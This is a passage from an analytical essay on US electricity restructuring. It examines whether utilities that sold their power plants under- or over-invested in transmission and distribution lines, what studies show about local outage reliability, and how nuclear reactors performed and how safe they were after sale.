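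## Investment in transmission and distribution after the power plants were sold

PJM can tell transmission owners which lines its region needs, but the owners have to build them. In the early 2000s, many people in the industry thought restructuring had removed the owners' incentive to do so. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that consultants described the grid as "gridlocked in a tangle of infrastructure problems and regulatory uncertainty". The Edison Electric Institute, the investor-owned utilities' trade body, estimated that maintaining the grid's existing level of adequacy would cost nearly $56 billion over ten years. Companies planned to spend only about $35 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EEI study forecasts need for $56 billion of transmission capacity* (2001). The institute's members would earn a regulated return on any extra spending, so they had an interest in a large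 estimate. The 2003 blackout drew wider attention to these warnings, although the first lines in Ohio failed because of trees.

### A decline that began before the reforms

Transmission spending had been falling since the 1970s. Hirst (2004) adjusted the figures for inflation in *U.S. Transmission Capacity*, a study that the same institute and the Department of Energy paid for. Investment by investor-owned utilities fell by an average of $83 million a year from 1975 to 1999, then rose by $286 million a year until 2003. Transmission investment equaled 10% of the industry's revenue in 1970, 4% in 1980 and just over 1% from 1985 to 2000. The share had therefore reached its low seven years before Congress opened wholesale competition in 1992, and eleven years before Order 888.

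| Period | Annual investment by investor-owned utilities |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s peak | about $4.5 billion |
| 1996–1999 average | $2.7 billion |
| 2000–2003 average | $3.6 billion |
| 2012 | $14.1 billion |
| 2019 | $23.5 billion |

The first three rows are in 2003 dollars and the last two are not, so the table exaggerates the later growth. Spending still clearly began to rise around 1999, while utilities were selling their plants, and Brattle's *Annual U.S. Transmission Investments 1996-2025* (2026) projects that it will reach $40–50 billion a year.

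Transmission capacity gives critics of restructuring a better case than spending does. Hirst multiplied the length of each line by the power it could carry and divided the total by peak demand. This ratio rose by 3.3% a year from 1978 to 1982, then fell by about a quarter over the next 20 years. The decline was 0.9% a year in the first decade and 2.1% a year in the second, which included the reforms. But the mileage data are poor. In almost a fifth of the year-to-year comparisons, a region appears to have lost lines, which utilities rarely retire without replacing. New gas plants close to cities also reduced the need for long lines.

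None of this explains why the ratio started falling in 1982, a question Giberson raised on his blog. Brennan (2005) suggests in *Alleged Transmission Undersupply* that utilities had built too much transmission. If lines need more capital relative to labor than power plants do, the old incentive to overbuild would have been strongest for lines. High inflation in the early 1980s may then have reduced the real return and removed that incentive. Brennan derived this explanation from a model and did not test it. If he is right, some of the later decline happened because demand grew to use the excess capacity.

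The grid was under strain by then. To protect transmission lines, operators in the eastern United States held back or canceled power trades about 300 times in 1998 and nearly 2,000 times in 2003. Hirst thought the number of interventions might follow growth in trading more than growth in demand.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *National Transmission Grid Study* (2002) attributed transmission problems to an incomplete transition to competition. It estimated that relieving bottlenecks in California, PJM, New York and New England would save consumers about $500 million a year. But some of the worst bottlenecks in its model were on the lines from the Southeast into Florida, which would be full for 40 to 80% of the year. The Southeast had mostly kept its integrated utilities, so shortages of lines between regions also occurred where power plants and grids had not been separated.

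### Why a worthwhile line may go unbuilt

Suppose two neighboring regions each use 10,000 megawatts around the clock, whatever the price. Power costs $30 per megawatt-hour in the west and $50 in the east. A new line carries 1,000 megawatts eastward, which raises the western price to $33 and lowers the eastern price to $45.

| Who | Change per hour |
|---|---|
| Western customers | −$30,000 |
| Western plant owners | +$31,500 |
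| Eastern customers | +$50,000 |
| Eastern plant owners | −$47,500 |
| Whoever collects the price difference on the line | +$12,000 |
| Total | +$16,000 |

The total, $140 million a year, is the saving from running cheaper plants. If the line costs $120 million a year, it is worth building. But a private company whose only revenue was the price difference between the regions would collect just $105 million and lose money. Some of the others who gain from the line have to contribute, and they will argue about how much. Western customers will object to paying anything, since the line raises their bills. When the regions are in different states, each state's regulator is responsible only for the gains and losses in its own state.

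Whether the eastern company supports the line depends on its business. If it owns only wires, lower power prices cost it nothing, and it would welcome the chance to earn a return on the line. If it also owns all the eastern plants and sells their output at market prices, it loses $47,500 an hour and has a strong reason to obstruct the line. If it also serves all the eastern customers at a fixed price, it saves $50,000 an hour on the power they use and comes out slightly ahead. The main concern is the intermediate case, a company that sells its plants' output at market prices and has some control over the lines.

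*Power Flows* (Hausman, 2025) estimated the size of this motive. Transmission bottlenecks in two major American markets wasted $2 billion in 2022. Without them, four companies would together have earned $1.3 billion less that year, and wind farms would have earned about $800 million more. In the working-paper version, two of Entergy's utilities, in Arkansas and Louisiana, accounted for $930 million of the drop, according to Utility Dive. *Transmission lowers US generation costs but generator incentives are not aligned* (Hausman and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to the 48 contiguous states and found that suppliers on the East Coast in particular would lose money without bottlenecks.

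These estimates measure the motive to block transmission lines and don't prove that any company blocked one. They may also overstate what shareholders stood to lose, because Entergy's utilities are integrated and state regulators take market earnings into account when they set rates. But the estimates count against the idea that separation causes underinvestment in the grid. Entergy's utilities had joined a regional market without selling their plants, and selling them to an unrelated company would have removed the motive.

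Separation creates a different problem, which Brennan illustrates with a case based on Alberta. A regulated company can build one line big enough for two new power plants. Demand is growing, so ideally one plant would open soon and the other some years later. An integrated utility would choose both dates itself. After separation, the regulator decides when to build the line and what to charge for it, and each developer decides when to build its plant. To get the timing right, the regulator would need to know the developers' costs, and it would then in effect be planning the plants too.

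Brennan also cites evidence that such coordination is valuable. One study found that the same services cost about 12% more from separate companies than from an integrated one, and 10 of the 11 studies in a later survey found some saving from integration. The 12% estimate dates from 1991, before independent operators took on some of this coordination.

### What governments tried

Texas dealt with the Alberta problem by building the lines first. In 2005 the legislature told the state's utility commission to choose windy areas, called competitive renewable energy zones, and have lines built to them before most of the wind farms existed. By early 2014 the wires companies had finished about 3,600 miles of high-voltage line. The program cost about $7 billion, roughly $2 billion more than the first estimate, and the commission charged it to all customers on the main Texas grid. The share of wind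 power that the grid operator had to turn away, mostly for lack of lines, fell from 17% in 2009 to under 1% in 2014.

Texas had separated plants from wires more thoroughly than any other state, so separation didn't prevent a large, coordinated building program. But the state's main grid lies entirely within its borders, an unusual advantage that let one commission approve the routes and decide who paid. The commission also went ahead despite the risk that the wind farms would not be built, and customers bore that risk.

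Elsewhere FERC had to work through many owners and states. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required it to reward investment in transmission. In Order 679 (2006), FERC offered owners higher returns and protected them from the cost of projects that fail for reasons outside their control. The extra 0.5% return on equity for joining an RTO dates from this policy. It is worth about $2.5 million a year on a $1 billion line half financed by shareholders.

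Transmission spending had been rising since about 1999, before Order 679, and it continued to rise afterward. EIA's *Investment in electricity transmission infrastructure shows steady increase* (2014) also attributes the increase to new wind farms, population growth in the South and West, higher steel and labor costs, and market reforms. The bonus for RTO membership goes to companies that would have stayed in an RTO anyway, so it is a poor way to get any particular line built.

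Order 1000 (2011) required transmission owners to plan together as a region and to charge the cost of regional lines roughly in line with the benefits. It also ended the existing utilities' automatic right to build regional lines, so that other companies could compete for them. Utilities kept that right for local projects paid for by their own customers, so they risked losing only regional projects to rivals. The process has produced few lines between regions. Order 1000 can't be the whole reason, since Hirst had already found in 2004 that most planned projects served local needs and few crossed a boundary between utilities.

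FERC's Order 1920 (2024) requires regions to plan at least 20 years ahead, count a standard list of benefits and consult the states about who pays. It is too recent for any line planned under it to be in service.

Handing control of the lines to an independent operator seems to have raised spending as well. In a working paper, *Market Structure and Transmission Investments in U.S. Electricity Markets*, Liu (2025) followed 213 utilities from 1995 to 2020 and compared those that had joined an operator's market with those that had not yet joined. Joining raised transmission investment by about $36 million a year per utility, nearly half the average. The result held even when Liu allowed for a 70% deviation from the joiners' earlier trend. For lines of 345 kilovolts and above, which carry power between regions, the basic estimate showed no increase. Another estimate showed an increase of $6.7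 million, but it disappeared with a deviation of just 3%. The extra money seems to have gone mostly into smaller lines and equipment.

### The wires of utilities that sold their plants

Liu studied the effect of joining a market, while Cicala is the main source on the separate effect of selling the plants. He used the financial reports that 123 utilities filed with FERC for 1993 to 2009 to compare the 44 that divested with the other 79.

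The utilities that later divested were larger and charged households about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1997, compared with 8 cents at the others. Cicala therefore matched each divested utility with the five traditional ones within 500 miles that had the most similar amount of capital before the sales. A small Vermont utility could serve as a comparison for a similar company in upstate New York, but not for the one serving New York City. He then used difference-in-differences to compare how much each group's wires capital grew, adjusting for the amount of power delivered. He stopped in 2009 because federal grants for smart meters and a fall in gas prices would have distorted the comparison in later years.

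In 1997 the average matched utility that went on to divest owned about $2.7 billion of transmission and distribution equipment. If that amount had grown as its neighbors' did, it would have reached about $4.7 billion nine years after the sales began. The actual figure was about $0.45 billion (9.5%) higher, so most of the growth would have happened without divestiture.

About $0.4 billion of the extra investment was in distribution. The extra investment was roughly $30 million a year, which is hard to distinguish from noise in any single year but accumulates over time. If divestiture had no effect, a gap in distribution capital as large as the one after nine years would arise by chance about 1 time in 200. The estimate barely changed when Cicala chose the comparison group in other ways.

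The extra investment in transmission was about $50 million, or perhaps $100 million if it took a while to start, and none of his yearly estimates is reliably different from zero. His study is good evidence that divestiture didn't reduce investment in local distribution lines. For transmission, which worried people in the early 2000s, it shows no harm but can't rule out a small effect in either direction.

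Cicala argues that the utilities were replacing what they had sold. Once the plants were gone, wires were the only part of the rate base they could still expand, and many companies had cash from the sales to invest. State regulators also tend to pay more attention to a price increase than to a saving that customers never receive. If cheaper generation takes half a cent off the bill, a utility can add half a cent in delivery charges with few complaints. By 2009 the divested utilities as a group owned as much capital, in nominal dollars, as they had in 1993, even without the plants. The figures fit this account, but Cicala didn't test his explanations against one another.

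He acknowledges that matching 44 divested utilities in a varied country can't account for every difference between companies, and that something else may have changed at those utilities but not at their neighbors. His results describe utilities that divested in states where power was expensive, and might not hold in the Southeast.

Cicala also did not measure outages. He says the money may have gone into upgrades that integrated utilities had put off for years, which customers would value, or into overpriced equipment sitting in warehouses. In either case, a 10% return on $0.45 billion adds $45 million a year to the bills of the average matched utility's customers, about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, before depreciation.

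The study also leaves out spending on tree trimming and operator training, which would have mattered most in Ohio in 2003. These are running costs, so they don't appear in the capital stock. A utility could increase its capital stock by 9.5% and still fail to keep trees away from its lines.

### Replacing old lines without outside review

According to Brattle, about half of transmission investment is based on utilities' own local criteria, mainly the age of equipment, and never goes through regional planning. At the spending Brattle expects, that half would be $20–25 billion a year. Most transmission investment overall is justified as necessary for reliability, without a comparison of costs and benefits. Brattle thinks more expensive equipment and growing demand are the main reasons for higher spending, so part of the increase does not pay for additional lines.

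In PJM, supplemental projects are those that transmission owners propose for their own reasons and that PJM's reliability tests do not require. PJM checks that they won't harm the rest of the grid but does not decide whether they are needed. According to CBS News' *Measure to reduce energy costs passes in Maryland legislature* (2026), Maryland Senate President Bill Ferguson said such projects had cost or would cost the state's customers $3.5 billion over 20 years without review. Ferguson was promoting a bill, and his figure doesn't show how much of the money was wasted. The bill, which passed in April 2026, extends the state commission's oversight to all transmission projects and requires those that federal regulators approve to improve reliability at a reasonable cost. It also ends the extra return utilities earn for belonging to a regional grid, on the grounds that Maryland's utilities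 already have to belong.

Knowledge Problem's *Regional Transmission Organizations as Market Platforms IV* argues that utilities prefer local lines because long-distance ones would expose their own power plants to competition. That may be true of companies like Entergy, but it can't explain every case, because Exelon, the parent of Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), gave up its power plants in 2022. A company that owns only wires has simpler reasons to prefer local projects, which need fewer approvals and carry no risk of losing the work to a competitor.

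The utilities also have a reasonable defense. Most outages that customers notice start on local equipment, much of which is old. Hirst pointed out that the benefit of preventing an outage is hard to put in dollars, since it depends on who loses power, when, and with how much warning. A strict cost-benefit test could therefore reject useful work. BGE warned that limits on how utilities plan and recover their costs could delay critical investment.

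Age alone is weak evidence that equipment needs replacing, though. At North Hyde, an oil sample gave a clearer warning than the transformer's age did. A state commission could ask for similar evidence of a line's condition before it lets a utility replace the line and earn a return on the new one for decades.

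## Studies of local reliability in restructured and integrated systems

Most power interruptions start on local lines. Utilities that sold their power plants later invested more in wires than similar utilities that kept theirs, but more equipment does not always mean fewer outages. A direct test would compare how outage duration and frequency (SAIDI and SAIFI) changed after the sale at the divested utilities with how they changed at utilities that kept their plants. Nobody seems to have published such a study, even in the work on American restructuring since 2024. The available research covers related questions, mainly what the wires businesses cost to run and whether penalties for poor service shorten outages.

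### Why the direct comparison is missing

Good outage records for American utilities began too late to cover much of the period before restructuring. *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, a student paper by Malla at Illinois State University, compiles SAIDI and SAIFI for 62 investor-owned utilities in 19 states, gathered by searching websites and contacting companies and state commissions. The figures start in 1998, and because states kept records for different periods, they cover only 684 of a possible 868 utility-years. Most of the large plant sales were between 1999 and 2001, so a typical divested utility would have at most two or three years of data before its sale.

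Utilities also differed in how long an outage had to last to be counted. Most used five minutes, but a few used one or two. Malla kept only the figures that used the five-minute rule and excluded major storms.

Even with consistent records, a modest effect would be hard to detect. SAIDI in Malla's sample averaged 125 minutes, with a standard deviation of 69 minutes across utilities and years. Suppose researchers compared one year's SAIDI at 30 divested utilities with that of 30 others. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of

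69 × √(2/30) ≈ 18 minutes

Only a gap of about 36 minutes, or 28% of the average, would stand out clearly from chance. Following each utility for many years would be more precise, but researchers would need the missing early records.

### Did the wires businesses become less efficient?

Kwoka, Ozturk and Pollitt (2008), in *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution*, asked whether selling power plants had made the remaining business less efficient. They followed 73 distribution businesses of major utilities from 1994 to 2003. They counted 28 of these as having divested because each lost at least half of its generating plant from one year to the next. The 28 supplied 69% of their own power in 1994 and 19% in 2003.

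The researchers used data envelopment analysis, which gives each company a score between 0 and 1. The score is the lowest cost at which the best-performing companies could deliver the same service, divided by what the company spends. Service means the power sold, the number of customers and the length of the lines. If a company spends $100 million a year and the best performers could do the same job for $70 million, it scores 0.70. The average score was 0.69.

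Eight of the 28 utilities divested because a state law or commission ordered them to. The other 20 did so voluntarily or in return for something, such as approval for a merger. The table shows how scores changed after the sales, with each change expressed as the rise in running costs that would cause the same change at an average company.

| Utilities | Compared with | Change in score | Equivalent rise in costs |
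|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 that divested | The 45 that kept their plants | −0.008 | 1% |
| 20 not under orders | The 45 that kept their plants | +0.001 | none |
| 8 under orders | The 45 that kept their plants | −0.029 | 4% |
| 8 under orders, from the second year | Their own earlier scores | −0.148 | 27% |

The best-known finding, that forced divestiture cut efficiency by about 20%, comes from the last row. That estimate is based on the eight utilities alone. When the researchers included utilities that had kept their plants, the estimated loss fell to 4% and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

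A utility's score can also fall when its own costs haven't changed, because the study compared it each year with that year's best performers. But scores rose slightly for the 20 other divesting utilities, measured the same way, so an industry-wide change is unlikely to explain the large drop. With only eight companies, though, one or two unusual cases could account for much of it. The study is some evidence that forced sales did harm, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

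Forced sales are also hard to distinguish from voluntary ones. American Electric Power could buy a rival only if the companies agreed to sell more than 1,000 megawatts of plants in Texas. The researchers themselves doubted that many sales in these years were truly voluntary.

The larger problem for reliability is that the score includes spending but not outages. If the company that spends $100 million adds $5 million of tree trimming, its score falls from 0.70 to 0.67, even if its customers lose power much less often. If it instead cuts $5 million of trimming, its score rises to 0.74. A falling score could therefore reflect either waste or better maintenance.

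Kwoka and colleagues' main measure of cost leaves out capital. When they added each year's capital spending, the estimated efficiency loss for the eight utilities, compared with those that kept their plants, was larger (0.055) and statistically significant. This loss may partly reflect the extra spending on wires that Cicala found, which he counted as investment and Kwoka's team counted as inefficiency.

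### Separation and competition together

A newer study, *The Effects of Vertical Separation and Competition* (Pollitt, Sadeghi and Triebs, 2024), covers more utilities and more of the industry's costs. Its authors used the accounts of 138 utilities from 1994 to 2006, 29 of which they counted as divested, to test whether competition in generation had saved more than separation had cost. They compared the divested utilities with utilities in states that had not restructured to estimate the combined effect of separation and competition. To estimate the effect of separation alone, they compared the divested utilities with those in restructured states that had kept their plants.

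The combined effect was a saving under all three cost models. The largest estimate was about $16 billion by 2006, or 8.5% of the divested utilities' costs, and the smallest was less than a third of that. The effect of separation alone was positive in two models and negative in the third.

The savings came from power purchasing. In the version that treats each activity separately, distribution became less efficient after divestiture, which agrees with the earlier study. The summary averages, which I divided by the number of customers, show where the divested utilities' costs were higher.

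| Distribution cost per customer per year, in 2000 dollars | Not divested | Divested |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $208 | $212 |
| Capital costs | $144 | $217 |

These averages are not adjusted for differences that existed before the sales. Still, running costs, which include tree trimming and repair crews, were almost the same. They don't suggest that divested utilities saved money by neglecting maintenance, although a utility could spend the same amount and do less work.

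The higher capital costs may partly come from how the researchers divided company-wide payments. They assigned interest, taxes and dividends to distribution according to its share of the company's equipment. Suppose a utility owns $2 billion of local wires and $3 billion of power plants and makes $300 million of such payments. The researchers would assign 40%, or $120 million, to distribution. If the utility sells the plants and its payments fall only to $180 million, perhaps because it pays some of the proceeds to shareholders, they would assign all $180 million to distribution. Distribution's capital costs would appear to have risen by half, even if the local wires had not changed.

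Pollitt and colleagues mention two possible explanations: cost shifting and the loss of savings from running plants and wires together. They note that several states let utilities move fixed costs from generation to the wires to make competition look more successful. They did not measure outages either, so their study helps to judge whether restructuring saved money but provides little evidence about reliability.

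### Comparing countries

Researchers have also studied separation by comparing 15 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1987 to 2013. These countries restructured to different degrees, and the researchers used indices that rate each one from 0 to 6 on opening the market to new companies, privatization and vertical separation. This let them estimate the effect of each reform while holding the other two constant, which the American studies could not do as well.

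The study measured network faults as minutes of disturbance in each country relative to the length of its grid. None of the three reforms had a statistically significant effect on this measure. This part of the study covered only eight European countries from 2002 and three more from 2009. Its data came from the yearbooks of high-voltage grid operators, so they probably miss most faults on local lines. An earlier comparison of 14 continental European countries between 2001 and 2010 found that network reliability got worse after separation. The two studies covered similar countries and years but disagree, so neither is strong evidence.

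The 15-country study found clearer effects on spare capacity. The average country could supply 1.19 times its peak demand. Moving from the most closed market to the most open lowered this ratio by about 0.17, and the greatest separation in the sample lowered it by about 0.22. Privatization raised it by about 0.15, though that estimate was less certain.

The estimates show that separation can reduce spare capacity while having no measurable effect on network faults, but they can't simply be added up. Subtracting their total from average spare capacity would imply that a fully restructured country couldn't meet its own peak demand, and that average already includes countries that had reformed. Many systems also started with more plants than they needed, so some of the decline was an intended saving.

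### What quality standards have achieved

During restructuring, American states often cut regulated retail prices and then froze them for several years. A freeze gives a utility the same reason to cut maintenance as a British price cap, whether or not the utility still owns power plants. Some states therefore added quality standards, which fine a utility that misses a target for outages. Malla cites a 2007 count of 20 states with such plans. Few of them offered rewards as well as penalties.

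Malla studied these standards and did not examine divestiture. Utilities with standards averaged 108 minutes of outages a year, compared with 144 at those without. Most of that gap disappeared after Malla accounted for differences such as the number of customers per mile of line and how much of the system was underground. The remaining effect was a reduction in SAIDI of just under 4%, or about five minutes a year. The effect on SAIFI was not statistically significant.

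Even this small effect is uncertain. According to the paper, utilities with standards spent 22% more per customer on operations, roughly $150 a year, and each extra dollar cut their outage time by 0.6%. Together, these figures would imply that standards cut outage time by more than half, which is inconsistent with the 4% estimate. The text also describes outages as getting longer by about 2% a year, while the table shows them getting shorter. The states that adopted standards may have differed in other ways too, so the paper is a weak basis for a firm estimate.

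The evidence from abroad is more favorable. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2003 to 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, SAIDI fell by an average of 40% and SAIFI by 45%. Many of these companies probably began with much longer outages than American utilities, which made improvement easier. Other changes during the period, such as better equipment, may also have contributed.

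Economists studied Italy's largest electricity distributor, which served 86% of the market, and found that payments for quality led it to change its investment, rather than higher investment leading to the payments. The distributor belonged to Enel, which also owned power plants, so such incentives can work inside a group that has kept its generation business.

Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (2009) argues that reliability declined in Ontario after ten years of incentive regulation. If so, the reason may be that the regulator rewarded low costs and paid too little attention to quality. Divestiture can't have been the main reason for any decline, because municipalities owned most of the local distributors, which had generally bought their power from a provincial company and so had few plants to sell.

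### What the studies can and cannot show

| Study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Cicala, 123 US utilities, 1993–2009 | Divestiture did not reduce investment in local wires | Whether the extra investment prevented outages |
| Kwoka and colleagues, 73 US utilities, 1994–2003 | Forced sales may have raised distribution costs | Whether higher costs meant waste or better service |
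| Pollitt and colleagues, 138 US utilities, 1994–2006 | Restructuring probably lowered total costs, though not those of distribution | Any effect on outages |
| 15 OECD countries, 1987–2013 | Separation and open markets went with less spare capacity | Much about faults on local lines |
| Malla, 62 US utilities, 1998–2011 | Standards may slightly shorten outages | Any effect of divestiture, or a reliable size for the effect of standards |
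| Weiss and colleagues, 143 Latin American and Caribbean distributors, 2003–2019 | Outages fell sharply after quality incentives began | How much US utilities would gain |

None of these studies can directly show whether divestiture made local power cuts more common. But divestiture probably mattered less than quality standards, because owning power plants gives a utility very little extra reason to maintain local lines.

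Suppose an American distributor with frozen prices trimmed fewer trees, as the British one did, and saved $5 million a year. Ten extra minutes without power per customer would again leave 333 megawatt-hours undelivered. If the distributor earned $40 for delivering each megawatt-hour, it would lose about $13,000. If it also owned the power plants and made $30 on generating each megawatt-hour, it would lose another $10,000. In both cases, the savings would be more than 200 times the loss.

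Selling the plants would change the utility's decision only if the trimming cost between $13,000 and $23,000, a tiny range for a company of this size. A standard that charges the utility $600,000 for each extra minute would cost it $6 million and make the cut in trimming unprofitable, whoever owns the plants.

Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Quality of Service* warns regulators about the motive to give rivals worse access to the network. That motive matters little for ordinary outages, because a fallen branch cuts off everyone on the line, whichever company sells them power.

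A standard enforced only by fines gives a utility no financial reason to do better than its target. If the target is 120 minutes of outages a year and a utility averages 110, it could let that average rise to 120 without paying a fine.

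## Power plants after sale: maintenance, forced outages and nuclear safety

Selling power plants affected the plants much more than the local lines that utilities kept. The plants' new owners could no longer count on regulators to cover their costs, while the utilities had little new reason to neglect their lines. Nuclear reactors provide the best evidence of how plants performed after sale, because utilities sold about half of the country's reactors and kept the rest, and every owner still had to report output and safety problems to the federal government. Researchers know less about how sold coal and gas plants performed, because independent owners don't file the detailed accounts that utilities do.

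### What an owner gains by keeping a reactor running

In the late 1990s some policymakers feared that companies selling power at market prices would ignore safety. A merchant owner keeps what it saves, so it might cut staff or postpone repairs. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, could follow only six sold plants from the late 1990s to 2002. Employment fell by an average of 18% at those plants and by about 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept. Six plants are too few to prove much, and a smaller staff may still do the same maintenance.

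The opposing argument starts from a reactor's operating costs. Fuel costs about $7 per megawatt-hour, and most other costs are the same whether or not the reactor is running. A two-reactor, 2,000-megawatt plant selling power at $60 per megawatt-hour makes about $106,000 per hour of operation after fuel costs. If it runs for 85% of the year instead of 80%, its owner earns about $46 million more that year.

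An integrated utility gained much less from those extra hours, because it could usually recover the cost of replacement power from its customers. State regulators rarely disallowed that cost, because they found it hard to tell bad management from bad luck and didn't want to seem to press a utility to run an unsafe reactor.

The profit motive might therefore improve or reduce safety. Replacing a worn pump prevents breakdowns and keeps the reactor earning money, whereas a long inspection costs the owner money. Data are needed to tell which effect was larger.

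### Sold reactors produced more

Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors in Davis and Wolfram's study, 36 of them by the end of 2002. The study uses monthly output from 1970 to 2009, measured as a percentage of each reactor's original design capacity. It compares changes in output at the sold reactors with changes at the others in the same months.

Sold reactors produced 6.5 percentage points more than the others before adjusting for differences between reactors. When Davis and Wolfram compared each reactor with its own past, the gain rose to about 10 points, because the sold reactors had previously performed worse than the others. Most of the gain came from fewer and shorter shutdowns. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) found a similar gain with more years of data.

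A gain of 10 percentage points across the 46,600 megawatts of reactors that independent companies owned in 2009 is like adding almost five large reactors. But the gain was largest in May and November, when demand is low and owners usually refuel, so it helped less at the summer peak.

Some of the gain after sale may have been a recovery that would have happened under any owner. Between 1996 and 1998, ten reactors were shut for at least a year, and utilities later sold seven of them. When Davis and Wolfram left out the long shutdowns, the gain shrank somewhat but remained large. Buyers also did not simply pick the most promising reactors, since utilities in every state except Michigan sold either all of their reactors or none. Leaving out the Northeast, which had more than half of the sold reactors, barely changed the result.

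The sales also put more reactors under experienced operators. In the mid-1990s the average reactor's operator ran fewer than three others, and by 2009 it ran more than six others. A large operator can keep its own refueling specialists and move them from plant to plant. Each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with a gain of about 0.5 points, so three or four more would explain only about 2 of the 10 points, and even that estimate is uncertain. Most of the gain seems to have come from the change in what owners earned by running their reactors.

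That change did not require a sale. From 1988 California paid PG&E a fixed price for each kilowatt-hour from its Diablo Canyon reactors, and their output rose substantially while PG&E was still an integrated utility. By the end of 1990, 60 reactors in 16 states were under an incentive scheme. The schemes had mixed success, perhaps because many of them tied a utility's return to the average performance of its plants and so gave it little reward for improving any one reactor.

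### Other countries and other fuels

American reactors may have responded unusually strongly to restructuring. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) applied a similar method to 552 reactors around the world from 1970 to 2017, measuring availability, the share of a reactor's maximum output that it was ready to produce. In the United States and Canada, separating privately owned reactors from the regulated wires business was associated with an increase in availability of about 7 percentage points. Elsewhere the gains were small or absent, and some partial reforms were associated with lower availability.

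| Country | Availability, 2009–2018 | Output lost to unplanned problems |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 90.8% | 1.9% |
| France | 75.4% | 8.9% |
| Britain | 74.6% | 13.3% |

Britain restructured earlier and more thoroughly than the United States, yet its reactors lost seven times as much output to unplanned problems. Most British reactors use a gas-cooled design that few other countries built, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of ownership. Benson also calls the results preliminary. A different method, meant to separate the effect of the reforms from whatever led countries to adopt them, gave smaller effects and possibly none, though Benson suspects errors in that calculation.

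Benson expected reforms to help most where a reactor's owner keeps the money from extra output. In many countries the state separated its reactors from the grid but still owned them, which may be why less changed there. Ontario's government also kept its eight reactors, but leased them to a private company, Bruce Power, which is paid a contract price for each megawatt-hour. Bruce Power therefore has much the same incentive as if it had bought them.

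Evidence from India suggests that separation can help even without private owners. Some states moved their coal plants out of integrated state utilities and into separate state-owned companies. Malik, Cropper and colleagues (2015) found that forced outages at those plants fell by 25% and availability rose by 10%, as Benson reports. A separate company has its own accounts, so a government can see more easily when its plants perform badly. If breakdowns had stopped a typical plant for 20% of the year, a 25% reduction would bring that down to 15%. Such a plant had more room to improve than an American reactor that already ran 90% of the time.

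The American results are probably least informative about gas plants that run for only a few hours a year. A reactor's owner loses money in almost every hour that it is shut, and reactors start and stop too slowly for an owner to shut one briefly to raise prices, as some gas plant owners apparently did in California. A seldom-used gas plant can be broken for months without its owner losing a sale, so the owner has less reason to keep it ready, especially for conditions as rare as the cold that shut down plants in Texas in 2021.

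### What happened to safety

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested the original fear directly. The study used difference-in-differences to compare the sold reactors with those that utilities kept, allowing for features such as size and technology. Four measures improved at the sold reactors relative to the others:

| Measure | What it counts | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
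| Initiating events | Unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction | Other researchers dispute the size of the improvement |
| Fires | Fires at the plant | They are rare, so a few cases can change the result |
| Escalated enforcement | The regulator's more serious penalties | The count also depends on how strict inspectors are |
| Radiation exposure | Doses that workers receive | Shorter shutdowns can reduce doses without making accidents less likely |

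Hausman describes the estimates as noisy, because unsafe events are uncommon. Emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, show how noisy they can be. Davis and Wolfram counted 831 scrams from 1999 to 2009, or 0.73 per reactor per year. Over five years, 48 reactors would have about 175 scrams and the other 55 about 200. If scrams happen at random and researchers compare five years before the sales with five years after, the standard error of the relative change is

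√(1/175 + 1/175 + 1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 15%

Plant sales would have to change the number of scrams by about 30% for the effect to be clearly distinguishable from chance. For events a tenth as common, the change would have to be about three times as large.

Davis and Wolfram estimated that scrams fell after sales, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.09). They could rule out an increase of more than about 5%. The sold reactors also ran for more hours, which gave them more chances to scram. If a reactor averages 0.73 scrams a year and its running time rises from 80% to 90% of the year, it becomes about 11% less likely to scram in any given hour of operation.

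The improvement in initiating events is less certain than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined it and found problems with the data and methods. After they corrected these, the effect was much smaller and less statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, so most of the apparent improvement depended on those two years. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019).

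The replication doesn't cover fires, penalties or radiation exposure, and it doesn't show that safety got worse. Taken together, the studies suggest that sold reactors were no less safe by these measures and probably somewhat safer. The prediction that market pressure would visibly damage safety within a decade was wrong.

### Common faults and rare disasters

The greatest danger from a reactor is a catastrophic accident, and no study of the sales could measure how likely one was. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, the 48 sold reactors would have a 91% chance of going 20 years without one. If selling a reactor doubled its risk, they would still have an 83% chance. Twenty years without an accident would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the sales had doubled the danger.

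Hausman therefore had to assume that reactors with fewer small faults are also less likely to have a disaster. This is reasonable for many faults, since a badly maintained plant tends to have problems of every kind. But some precautions matter only in a severe accident, and an owner's reasons for taking them differ from its reasons for preventing small faults.

The owner of a hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor, which makes $53 on each megawatt-hour, could make two repairs. Each would shut the reactor for ten days and cost the owner about $13 million in lost profit. One would replace a worn pump and lower the chance of a six-month breakdown by 10 percentage points. The other would fix an emergency cooling system and lower the chance of a catastrophic accident by 1 in 10,000. The accident would cost the public $200 billion, but the owner could lose at most $5 billion.

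| Repair | Owner's cost | Owner's expected saving | Public's expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pump | $13 million | $23 million | little |
| Emergency cooling | $13 million | $0.5 million | $20 million |

A merchant owner that cared only about profit would replace the pump and leave the cooling system alone. Its scram record would improve, and the neglected repair might not show up in any of Hausman's four measures. An integrated utility would have little reason to rush either repair, but it would also lose less by shutting down the reactor. Separation could therefore make matters worse for repairs like the one to the cooling system.

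### The regulator that can close a reactor

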